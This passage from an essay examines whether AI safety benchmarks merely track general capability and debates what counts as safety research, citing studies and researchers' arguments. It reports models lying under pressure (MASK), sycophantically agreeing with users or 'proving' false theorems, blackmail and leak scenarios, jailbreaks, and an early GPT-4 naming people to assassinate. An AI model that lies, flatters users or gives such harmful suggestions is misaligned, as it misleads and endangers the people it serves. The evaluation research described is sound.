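| A | 40 | 20 | −1.5 | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.25 | 25 | 70 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.25 | 40 | 75 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 0.75 | 55 | 40 | 50 |
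| E | 80 | 90 | 2.25 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Correlation with capability score | | | | 90% | −80% | 0% |

With only two tests, the method gives both equal weight. On truthfulness, the two rankings differ only in the order of models A and B, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The calculation uses only the order of the models, so this result doesn't mean that ability accounts for 90% of a model's truthfulness.

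Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests that measure similar skills, have a correlation of 81.5%.

### The results in 2024

These are the chat model results that bear most directly on RLHF and false answers:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation |
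|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model rates the answers highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer the model's answers to those of other models | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | Confidence matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | Confidence is high on right answers and low on wrong ones | 95.5% |
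| Sycophancy | The model doesn't repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and not with the capability score.

RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer, and MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly the same thing. Both correlated with capability about as strongly as the capability tests correlated with one another. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, although they had no training as assistants. A company therefore can't treat higher scores on these benchmarks as evidence that its model has become safer.

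TruthfulQA's correlation with general ability depends on the test format. When chat models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%, which is low by the researchers' standard. A model can avoid falsehoods on this test by holding back, since "I have no comment" counts as true. The correlation rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, because being both truthful and informative requires knowledge.

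More capable models did worse on sycophancy. The correlation was almost the same in base models, at −65.6%, so preference training can't fully explain the pattern.

The distinction between worst-case and average-case performance also did not predict which benchmarks tracked general capability. ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and the benchmark of human-written jailbreaks both use hostile inputs. The correlation with general capability was 81.5% for ANLI and −31.4% for the jailbreaks.

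### Why two measures of calibration disagree

The Brier score combines calibration with accuracy. In its usual form, where lower is better, it can be split into two parts:

average of (c − Y)² = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

As before, c is the model's confidence, and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among answers given with confidence c, p is the share that are right. The first term on the right measures calibration, and its square root is the root-mean-square calibration error. The second term shrinks as the model's answers become more reliably right, even if calibration stays the same.

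Suppose one model gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model gets 90% right but always reports 100% confidence. Its calibration error is 0.1, and its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The second model has the better Brier score because it is more accurate, although it is worse calibrated.

Models differ a lot in accuracy, so the part of the Brier score that depends on accuracy dominates comparisons across models. Ren and colleagues consider such comparisons misleading and recommend the root-mean-square error instead. But they accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. This works as long as the techniques don't change the model's accuracy.

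The evidence that calibration is separate from ability is weaker than the 20.1% figure suggests. The correlation was 38.6% on medical questions and 47.9% on questions about everyday physical situations, and the second figure is above the researchers' threshold for a low correlation. Even with 26 unrelated models, a measured correlation of 20% could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about −20% to 55%.

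Root-mean-square calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that further training made the GPT-4 base model less well calibrated. Comparing models before and after this training gives better evidence of its effects than a correlation across chat models. But chat training includes several steps, so the figure can't show how much of the change came from RLHF.

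### What the correlations leave open

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely tracked general ability, which makes safetywashing possible. They recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that developers stop presenting gains on highly correlated benchmarks as safety progress. They also advise safety researchers to focus on problems that more capable models won't solve by default.

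The warning to developers is well supported. If a score usually rises with ability, a higher score alone can't show that a company did anything extra for safety. The advice on what to research is harder to justify with these data.

A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular change to a model will do. Taller people tend to weigh more, but a diet can change someone's weight without changing their height. Similarly, RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's TruthfulQA score but hardly changed its exam results, even though TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with capability across models. And if calibration correlates only weakly with capability, a method that improves a model's calibration could still make it better at programming.

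More capable models may also have had more safety training, because they tend to be newer and their developers tend to have more money and more methods to choose from. Safety scores could then rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve them.

Developers' choices do seem to affect safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 models from 12 developers and found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on who made them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and safety averaged close to zero in fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail people or leak information. In rankings from around the end of 2025 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro placed first on capability but ninth on safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 placed second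 on capability and first on safety.

Eight of the 26 chat models in the 2024 analysis were different sizes of Qwen1.5, which probably had similar safety training. Comparing them partly limits this problem because it isolates the effect of size fairly well, but including all eight counts one developer's approach eight times.

A benchmark that tracks ability can still measure a real harm. More capable models probably give less bad advice about drug interactions, but the bad advice that remains can kill someone. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to capability progress, because more computing power will shrink them anyway.

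That forecast has been only partly right about false answers. Models have become far more knowledgeable since 2024, but even Claude Fable 5.2 often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. TruthfulQA tracked the part of the problem that improves with knowledge, but measured little of the habit of guessing.

A low correlation with general ability does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found a flaw in R-Judge, which tests how well models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts failed attempts as safe, so a model can look safer because it is incompetent.

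A model's safety score can depend as much on the scorer as on the model's behavior. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected 13 models' responses to the prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark. That benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the responses unsafe, while the scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, rated only about 12% of them unsafe. They also found that the safest and least safe models kept fairly stable rankings across benchmarks, but those in the middle shifted a lot. One of the 13 models moved by nine places.

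Ren and colleagues also concede that researchers should keep rechecking the correlations as training methods change. They acknowledge that more capable models aren't necessarily safer overall, since the same progress that makes models more truthful gives them more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The 2024 figures describe openly available models that are now long out of date. The closest repeat is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. The overall findings held for models released before October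 2024 and for those released after.

One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

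When only a few models are tested, a strong correlation between two benchmarks can easily be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between recognizing safe behavior on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −64% across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50% in either direction.

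The 2024 sycophancy result has not held up as a general rule:

- In *BrokenMath* (2025), which asked models to prove false theorems, stronger models tended to be less sycophantic, though not uniformly. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements.
- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found almost no change in sycophancy between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, although accuracy on the GPQA science questions rose from 62.1% to 91.9%.
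- *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covered models available in September 2026, found no significant trend in sycophancy by release date since 2024.

These results may differ because the tests measure different things. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), older tests check how often a model repeats a user's preferred answer, while newer ones cover behavior like giving in over several turns or excessively validating a user's self-image. Mathematical ability helps a model notice a false theorem, but it helps less when a user wants agreement on a matter of opinion, where the model may only need to work out what the user wants to hear.

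Some of the researchers behind the 2024 analysis have since built a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reason to make a false statement, then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to find out what it represented as true. They counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted those answers. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy but −59.9% for honesty.

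Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. The benchmark counts a lie only when a model contradicts an answer it otherwise gives consistently. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their higher honesty scores may partly reflect less knowledge. The result is still strong evidence that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

### Changing one model at a time

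Researchers can measure a safety method's effects by giving two identical copies of a model the same amount of further training, but using the method on only one. They would then run both copies on a safety benchmark and a wide range of capability tests. The difference in safety scores would show the method's benefit. If the copy trained with the method scored higher on the capability tests, the gain would be the method's capability externality; if it scored lower, the loss would be its alignment tax.

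Three experiments on false answers have come close to this design, and their effects on right and false answers differed widely. Adjusting a search agent's reward to match what it could answer made false answers much rarer and right answers slightly rarer. CalibraRL produced more right answers and fewer false ones on trivia questions, while rewarding Qwen2.5 only for right answers increased both. All three tested factual questions, so a single correlation between capability and truthfulness could not have predicted these differences.

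A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful in such a test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can be useful if it is sensitive to a meaningful intervention, even if it is unsuitable as a broad measure of capability. If TruthfulQA scores rise and a wide range of capability scores don't, greater general ability is unlikely to explain the rise.

When a method raises both capability and safety scores, researchers can use the trend across models as a baseline. Suppose each point of capability usually comes with four extra points on a truthfulness test, and a new method raises capability by half a point and truthfulness by ten points. The trend would account for two of the ten points, leaving eight that may be differential safety progress. If more capable models also had more safety training, the trend overstates the effect of capability, and the true figure is higher than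 eight.

To separate safety progress from general ability, researchers need to measure both. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues made two Llama-2 models more honest by adding an instruction to be truthful, and also by adjusting their internal representations, with gains of 6.6 to 13.1 percentage points. But the experiment measured only honesty, so it can't show whether either method changed the models' general capabilities.

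A method that improves one kind of safety can harm another. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to prioritize accuracy. The instruction made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them became significantly more likely to fail in the opposite way, by being cold or paternalistic. Measuring only sycophancy and capability would have missed the second effect.

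Ren and colleagues considered requiring researchers to hold the model constant, but doubted that the rule would last. Once a benchmark becomes popular, they argue, people will use it to compare different models anyway. Early research on whether image classifiers could handle distorted pictures used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as is done with root-mean-square calibration error.

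Their objection is strongest for public rankings, where companies enter finished models and outsiders can't hold the training fixed. It is weaker for a funder or journal deciding whether a particular method works, since either can require both safety and capability results. A benchmark that correlates weakly with general ability helps in both situations, but it doesn't replace capability tests, because a method can improve safety and capability at the same time.

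Holding the model fixed has practical limits too. Most outside researchers can't retrain the leading models, and results from small models may not apply to large ones. In Anthropic's early RLHF experiments, for example, the same kind of training lowered the test scores of small models and raised those of large ones. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several model sizes.

Even reliable results can be hard to interpret when safety and capability move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for managing these trade-offs. If a method prevents ten dangerous answers but also prevents a hundred correct ones, a hospital and a search company could reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

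## By what test should failure-reduction research count as safety research?

Whether work counts as safety research depends on the test used, as well as on the method's measured effects on safety and capability. People have proposed judging research by its aim, by whether it improves safety separately from general capabilities, by its net effect on the danger from AI, and by whether companies would have done it anyway. These tests often give different results for RLHF and hallucination reduction.

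### The aim of the research

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. They count research on RLHF as AI safety.

They arrived at this definition by asking which concept of AI safety would best explain what existing safety research has in common and help reduce harm. They reject a narrower definition that covers only catastrophes from future systems, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models and applies to small and large harms alike. For example, a model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. They also reject limiting the field to engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.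 Under their broad definition, funders and policymakers can compare every way of reducing harm on its merits.

Almost any improvement in quality reduces some harm. A company that makes a shopping chatbot's product descriptions more accurate can say it is protecting customers with allergies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that their definition is trivially broad by listing work it excludes, such as research on whether a use of AI is legitimate or on new forms of political representation. But nothing on their list is an ordinary product improvement, so it doesn't settle whether the chatbot work counts as safety research. They do allow a project to belong to several fields, so the chatbot work could be both safety research and product development.

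They object to the catastrophe definition partly because two papers could report similar experiments while only one presents them as relevant to future systems. That objection also applies here, because one team could present a drop in false answers as harm reduction and another as better accuracy. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, think safety funding is especially likely to pay for capability work relabeled as safety when large programs have vague definitions.

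A funder could look for evidence of a project's aim by asking which result would count as failure. For example, would the company consider the project a success if the chatbot sold more products but customers with allergies were no safer? OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by how often labelers preferred its answers, and dropped a general question about whether the answers were harmful. That suggests usefulness mattered to OpenAI at least as much as preventing harm.

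Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, pointed out that if motives decide what counts as alignment research, even training a more powerful model would count, as long as the aim was to study its alignment. He also worried that judging motives favors people from the right social circle. Someone replied that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects, since people usually say what their motives are.

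Harding and Kirk-Giannini avoid part of this problem because they use a project's aim only to decide which field it belongs to. They would set priorities by how much harm each project is expected to prevent, so a funder who accepts their definition still has to estimate effects.

### Separating safety from capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a method improves performance on a safety goal and how much it changes performance on general capabilities, such as image recognition. The looser version of their test requires the method to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and the strict version also requires almost no capability gain.

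Their 15-question questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet", is about existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's potential. The first four questions ask how the work would reduce such risks, directly or indirectly, and how it might prevent a sudden, large loss of life. The next four are checkboxes for reasons the work might not matter in the long run. For example, researchers check a box if their results are fragile or if the method depends heavily on human supervision, as RLHF does. They then explain how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and argue the opposite case. Four more checkboxes cover capability gains, and the last question is for other comments.

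These are plausible answers to the four capability questions for three of the methods described earlier:

| Question | RLHF | Abstention training | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it advance tasks that capability researchers usually study? | Yes, such as summarization | Mostly no | Yes, such as answering questions |
| Does it improve anything on the list of general capabilities? | Yes, such as helpfulness | Not directly | Yes, such as informativeness |
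| Is the skill closely tied to people's general cognitive ability or education? | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

A "yes" counts against the work, but under the sheet's instructions no single answer is decisive. In one completed example, researchers built text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To save time, they also made GPT-2 generate text more efficiently, and efficiency is on the list of general capabilities. They left the box unchecked because other tools already offered similar speedups, so their answer depended on what would have happened anyway rather than on whether the work improved capabilities.

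The best argument for separability is that safety researchers should add something that ordinary progress won't. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without raising accuracy. For human feedback, they suggest modeling lasting values such as knowledge and friendship instead of preferences about tasks.

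But the test can exclude work for being useful, even when that work prevents real harm. Suppose one method halves a chatbot's dangerous drug advice by teaching it pharmacology, and another does so by making it refuse half of all drug questions. The refusal method passes the strict version of the test more easily, even though it leaves many patients without help.

Some alignment research may be impossible to separate from capabilities. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that if alignment means doing what the programmer intends, a chess program that wins more games is both more aligned and more capable. Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, also calls alignment a type of capability, since a very smart AI that doesn't do what people want is useless to them. On this view, a test that strictly requires safety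 research to be separable from capabilities would reject alignment methods for being effective.

The looser version allows such methods if they improve safety more than capabilities, but this requires a way to compare the two. Ten points on an honesty test can't be directly compared with ten points on a mathematics test, because the two scores have no common unit.

Whether a line of research counts as safety research can also change over time. Hendrycks has said that if research on adversarial robustness became the best way to make image classifiers more accurate, many capability researchers would take it up, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

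### Net effect

Paul Christiano objected that focusing on separability can favor research that accomplishes very little. He compared one unit of safety progress and no capability progress with ten units of safety progress and one of capability progress, where each unit takes similar labor to discover. He preferred the second result, and proposed judging research by roughly this formula:

net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

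Acceleration is how much the research brings powerful AI closer, and X is how much safety progress it would take to make up for one unit of acceleration. If project A produces one unit of safety progress and no acceleration, and project B produces ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration, the better choice depends on X:

| X | Net value of A | Net value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
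| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | −2 |

Project B is better than Project A if X is below 9 and worse if X is above 9. If X is above 10, B does more harm than good.

Projects can also be ranked by the ratio of safety progress to acceleration. B's ratio is 10, which is also the value of X that brings its net value to zero. A causes no acceleration, so it ranks higher whatever X is, even when B would do nine times as much good. Ranking by ratio makes sense if the world can tolerate only a fixed amount of acceleration, but net value is the better guide if researchers' time is the main constraint.

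To illustrate X, suppose each extra year to prepare for AGI lowers the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points. A week is then worth about 0.1 points, so a project that brings AGI a week closer reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 points in other ways. Someone who thinks early delays are worth little, as Christiano does, will choose a lower X. He complained that he hadn't seen reasonable rough calculations from people who emphasize capability externalities, but he didn't give a value for X either.

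*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short LessWrong post, applies the ratio to RLHF, which it treats as both an alignment technique and a capability technique. It argues that RLHF provides too little alignment for the acceleration it causes. RLHF helps a lot with the alignment needed to sell a product but much less with the kind needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. By the same reasoning, RLHF has a better ratio for someone who mainly cares about everyday harms. The post also predicts that people who join AI companies to work on alignment will often fail to find a project with a good ratio and settle for one they can barely defend to their acquaintances.

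The net effect also depends on how a safer system is used. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for a company to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. This can happen because people outside the company bear part of the harm when something goes wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous drug advice in one of every 20 answers, so no hospital uses it and no patients are harmed. Researchers reduce the rate to one in 1,000, and hospitals then use the chatbot for a million answers, about 1,000 of which are dangerous. Whether patients are better off depends on how many mistakes the staff would have made without it.

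Steiner argues that no piece of research is good or bad in itself, because its effect depends on what else people are developing. He compares AI research to a game with a technology tree, in which each discovery makes related ones easier to reach. Some paths lead to beneficial superintelligent AI and others to a kind that isn't beneficial. The hastiest researchers will immediately start building whichever kind becomes possible first. The player wants humanity to reach the beneficial kind first, but many other players want profit or knowledge, or just want to reach superintelligence quickly.

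In this game, making AI systems robust to unusual inputs helps if researchers already have a sound design for beneficial AI that is missing only robustness, but does harm if robustness is the last thing a dangerous design lacks.

Steiner thinks RLHF is somewhat less worrying than robustness in this respect. Most people who use RLHF want what its inventors wanted, which is to get complicated human preferences into an AI system. Robustness is a step toward many goals, so others are more likely to use it for something unrelated to alignment. But RLHF can still make larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to build them safely.

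He also doubts that safety researchers can assume their effect on capabilities is negligible. There may be 1,000 AI workers for each one in alignment, but he counted only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at a major 2022 conference, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that work. Few of those papers were relevant to superintelligence, so he guessed that a safety researcher was really competing with closer to ten people. Christiano estimated a much smaller effect. He thought that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

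### Who else would do it, and who will use it

A funder may care less about a project's total results than about what it adds to work that would happen anyway. Guest and colleagues argue that governments and charities should prefer work that reduces large-scale risks over work that mainly makes AI useful, because companies already have strong reasons to do the latter and public money might just replace theirs. Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect risk reduction because they face pressure from rivals, because usefulness is easier to measure than risk, and because companies may keep most of the profits from AI without bearing most of the damage from a catastrophe.

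Companies' publications give some idea of the research they do without outside support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about human feedback, three were about honesty, one was about creating small examples of misaligned models to study, and none was specifically about the safety of several AI systems interacting. The count leaves out unpublished work and is now more than two years old, but it suggests that human feedback needed outside money less than other areas did.

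How neglected a research area is can change quickly. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas by how neglected they were. He gave preference learning, which includes RLHF, 5 out of 10 for 2015, 1 for 2020 and a predicted 0 for 2030. He expected companies to pursue it anyway because they want to know what their customers like. A grant for the same experiment could therefore have added a lot in 2015 and almost nothing a few years later.

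But counterfactual contribution is a strange way to define safety research. A carmaker that tests its brakes to avoid lawsuits is still working on safety. If every AI company began searching for catastrophic failures, those searches would still be safety research, although a charity might have less reason to pay for them. The test is more useful for deciding who should fund a project than for deciding whether it counts as safety research.

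The test is also hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research. A company might have made the same discovery five years later, after many people had been hurt.

Critch later argued that the value of safety research depends on who uses it. Someone building a dangerous AI can get true answers from a system trained to tell the truth, and code from one trained to be obedient. He wanted technical researchers to think explicitly about how people would apply their work. One critic replied that obedience could still help on average, if an AI system nobody controls is much more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong people.

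### Applying the tests

The four tests give different answers for the kinds of research discussed so far:

| | Aim | Separability | Net effect | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed for early work, no today |
| Abstention training | Yes | Disputed | Probably yes | Disputed |
| Retrieval | Disputed | No | Disputed | Mostly no |
| Work on rare catastrophic failures | Yes | Disputed | Probably yes | Mostly yes |

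Under the aim test, whether RLHF counts as safety research depends on the project. The 2017 work on robots and video games had a clear safety motive, while InstructGPT was also meant to serve OpenAI's customers. The net effect is uncertain because people disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success and to later safety methods. As for counterfactual contribution, people disagree about how soon companies would have developed RLHF without the early safety work, but today companies plainly do not need safety funding to use it.

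Abstention training passes the separability test in some experiments but not others. It made one search agent more cautious but no more accurate, but CalibraRL also raised accuracy on trivia questions, so it would fail the strict version of the test. Benchmarks that reward guessing discourage companies from doing this work, though customers in medicine or law may pay for a model that abstains when it is uncertain. The net effect is probably good because the safety gains are often large and the gains in general ability small, although a more trustworthy product can still attract investment.

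Retrieval is usually meant to make a chatbot more useful, but a project that connects a chatbot to a database of drug interactions could be aimed mainly at preventing harm. Retrieval's net effect is disputed because access to documents makes answers more accurate and easier to check, but also helps the model with many other tasks, some of them dangerous. Companies have strong reasons to build retrieval systems, except perhaps for groups too small or too poor to be attractive customers.

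For rare catastrophic failures, whether safety research can be separated from capabilities research depends on whether the failure also stops the system from completing its task. Companies are likely to fix failures that do, so outside funding adds the most when a failure mainly hurts people other than the company and its customers.

### What to classify, and on what scale

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from applying one label to a whole technique. OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, then used it again to make the model more harmless. According to a tester quoted by Guest and colleagues, the early version tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The same technique increased the risk of misuse in the first round and reduced it in the second.

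A single project is easier to judge than a whole technique because it has a stated goal, a budget and measurable results. But a project can produce a method with many uses, and its funders may have no control over those uses. So it makes sense for funders to judge projects and for companies and regulators to judge particular uses. Labels for whole techniques are mostly useful for roughly guessing what a new project will do.

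In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) is skeptical of classifying research by its effects, because important discoveries often turn out to be useful in unexpected areas. Early physicists, for example, studied the motions of the stars and eventually found laws that apply on Earth. Ngo would instead look at the research itself. He considers work closer to alignment research if it deals with worst-case behavior and tries to understand how a model thinks, and closer to capability research if it improves average performance through engineering. He puts RLHF in between, and calls work on narrow products "applications research", which is neither.

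An advantage of this scale is that people can use it before they know the results. But Ngo admits that the placement of each field is subjective, and his placement of RLHF is debatable. He puts it in a "pessimistic-case" category between average and worst, but InstructGPT was trained to improve average reward on mostly ordinary requests. A single scale also can't show whether a project in the middle affects both safety and capabilities a lot or hardly affects either.

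Separate scores for safety and capability gains avoid that problem. They also let people with different values of X use the same evidence, whereas a yes-or-no answer depends on someone's value of X. A third score could show how likely companies are to do the work anyway. Critch gave interpretability, which makes AI systems' reasoning easier to understand, 8 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, but predicted that its neglect score would fall from 8 in 2015 to 2 in 2030. Combining those numbers into one label would hide that a field can remain valuable while needing less outside help.

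Funders must accept or reject each proposal, but they don't all need to use the same cutoff. Guest and colleagues note that a funder with a lot of money may run out of projects with excellent ratios and reasonably move on to ones with fairly good ratios. So the same project could deserve a grant from a large government program but not from a small charity.

Scores can look more precise than they are. Critch called his own "entirely subjective", and some reviewers of Guest and colleagues' report disagreed with its examples of research that reduces risk much more than it increases usefulness. Controlled comparisons of a model with and without a method can narrow disagreements about the method's direct effects, but they can't measure X or predict who will use the method.

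## Are capability gains a reason not to do safety research?

A project can count as safety research and still be unwise. *when is ai safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research makes companies more likely to deploy AI systems because it gets those systems to do more of what people want. If making AI safe is very hard, a system that seems safe at release probably isn't, and the research will have helped put it into use.

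Work can also be worthwhile without being safety research. Christiano points out that a smarter AI system is less likely to crash a car, cause a nuclear meltdown or start a war by misunderstanding the strategic situation. A company that improves its model purely for profit may therefore prevent some accidents, although he doesn't think such accidents are much of the danger from AI.

Calling RLHF or abstention training "safety research" doesn't settle whether anyone should work on it. Researchers whose safety work might also make AI more capable can try to avoid capability gains, accept them as a side effect or welcome them.

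### Avoiding the gains

Hendrycks and Woodside think researchers can study many safety problems without improving general capabilities, and they count more than a dozen such lines of research. Almost no paper on adversarial robustness, for example, has made image classifiers more accurate on ordinary pictures. Researchers who work on anomaly detection often start with a finished model and look for signs that an input is unfamiliar to it, without improving the model.

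They also argue that capability progress alone will leave some safety problems unsolved. They compared image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with their ability to detect anomalies. More accurate classifiers were generally better detectors, but the trend suggested that even perfect accuracy would bring the detection score to only about 88%. On this scale, 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means the detector always rates an unusual image as stranger than an ordinary one. Gaining the last 12 points would require methods aimed specifically at detection.

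One reason for safety researchers to avoid capability gains is to guard against self-deception. Hendrycks agrees that the underlying goal is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. But he doubts that researchers can judge this ratio fairly when the effects are uncertain, companies are competing and more capable models bring large rewards. He would rather they aim for a minimal effect on general capabilities, which they can measure, though he concedes that they won't always achieve it. He and Woodside would consider exceptions if safety progress ever became impossible without capability gains. They see no need to spend years improving general capabilities to study a safety problem afterward.

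Christiano replied that the supposedly clean areas are less clean than they look, because unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, and any work that makes real systems more robust will also make them more valuable. By Hendrycks's definition, this added value is a commercial effect, not a gain in general capabilities. Still, a robustness method may have no effect on products simply because no product uses it.

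They also disagreed about interpretability. Christiano expected that research revealing what a model is doing internally would help people build better models. Hendrycks said he couldn't name any leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate. Another participant expected that to change and linked to a paper on a new model design as an early example.

### Accepting the gains as a side effect

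Christiano thinks that a rule against useful safety work would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI adoption. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that researchers need basic fixes in place before they can make much progress on harder problems. It is hard to convince people that RLHF will leave some speculative problem unsolved if nobody has tried RLHF, especially while models still misbehave in more mundane ways.

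Building a basic version of RLHF also shows which problems are real. Christiano says much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback. Once researchers knew that it didn't, they could study the ways RLHF might fail even with plenty of feedback. They also gained practice in turning theory into working systems. Christiano worries that a field that avoided everything useful might do no engineering, and then be unable to implement its ideas when they were needed.

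He compares avoiding RLHF to opposing tax reform in the hope that a more painful system will turn voters against new taxes. That might help someone whose only goal is lower taxes, but it would probably increase the harm that taxes do.

He also expects the side effects to be small. He roughly estimates that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up AI by perhaps 3%, because extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts and progress also depends on computing power. He estimates that a similar number of safety researchers would speed it up by less than 1%, even if they ignored their side effects, because they aren't trying to speed it up.

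Christiano doesn't accept every kind of capability gain. He has more sympathy for the view that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study their dangers sooner. The capability gain is the purpose of that work, so it is likely to be larger. The safety research could also wait until someone else builds such a model, while a rule against all useful safety work would postpone some of it forever. He would also criticize companies more for how they release their products. Long before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot and used it for research without publicity, even though the company believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

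One participant in the discussion doubted that the side effects were so small, because safety researchers seemed to have had some of the most valuable ideas in AI, including human feedback. Christiano answered that clever ideas matter less than spending money on larger models. He thought people concerned about safety had sped up AI mainly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3, and that they had done that deliberately. His answer defends RLHF research, but it also means that some people who cared about safety did accelerate AI considerably.

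*What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, gives a less favorable history. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and pressed it to take language models seriously. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and that work later helped DeepMind develop Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted RLHF would work but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic also built an RLHF-trained assistant and presented it as alignment research.

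This history weakens the defense that someone else would have done the same work, because at all three companies that person was often another safety researcher who could offer the same excuse. If 50 researchers each bring AGI one day closer, together they could bring it about seven weeks closer, even though each would be right that their own contribution was small. The essay recommends that researchers choose as though they were deciding for many people besides themselves.

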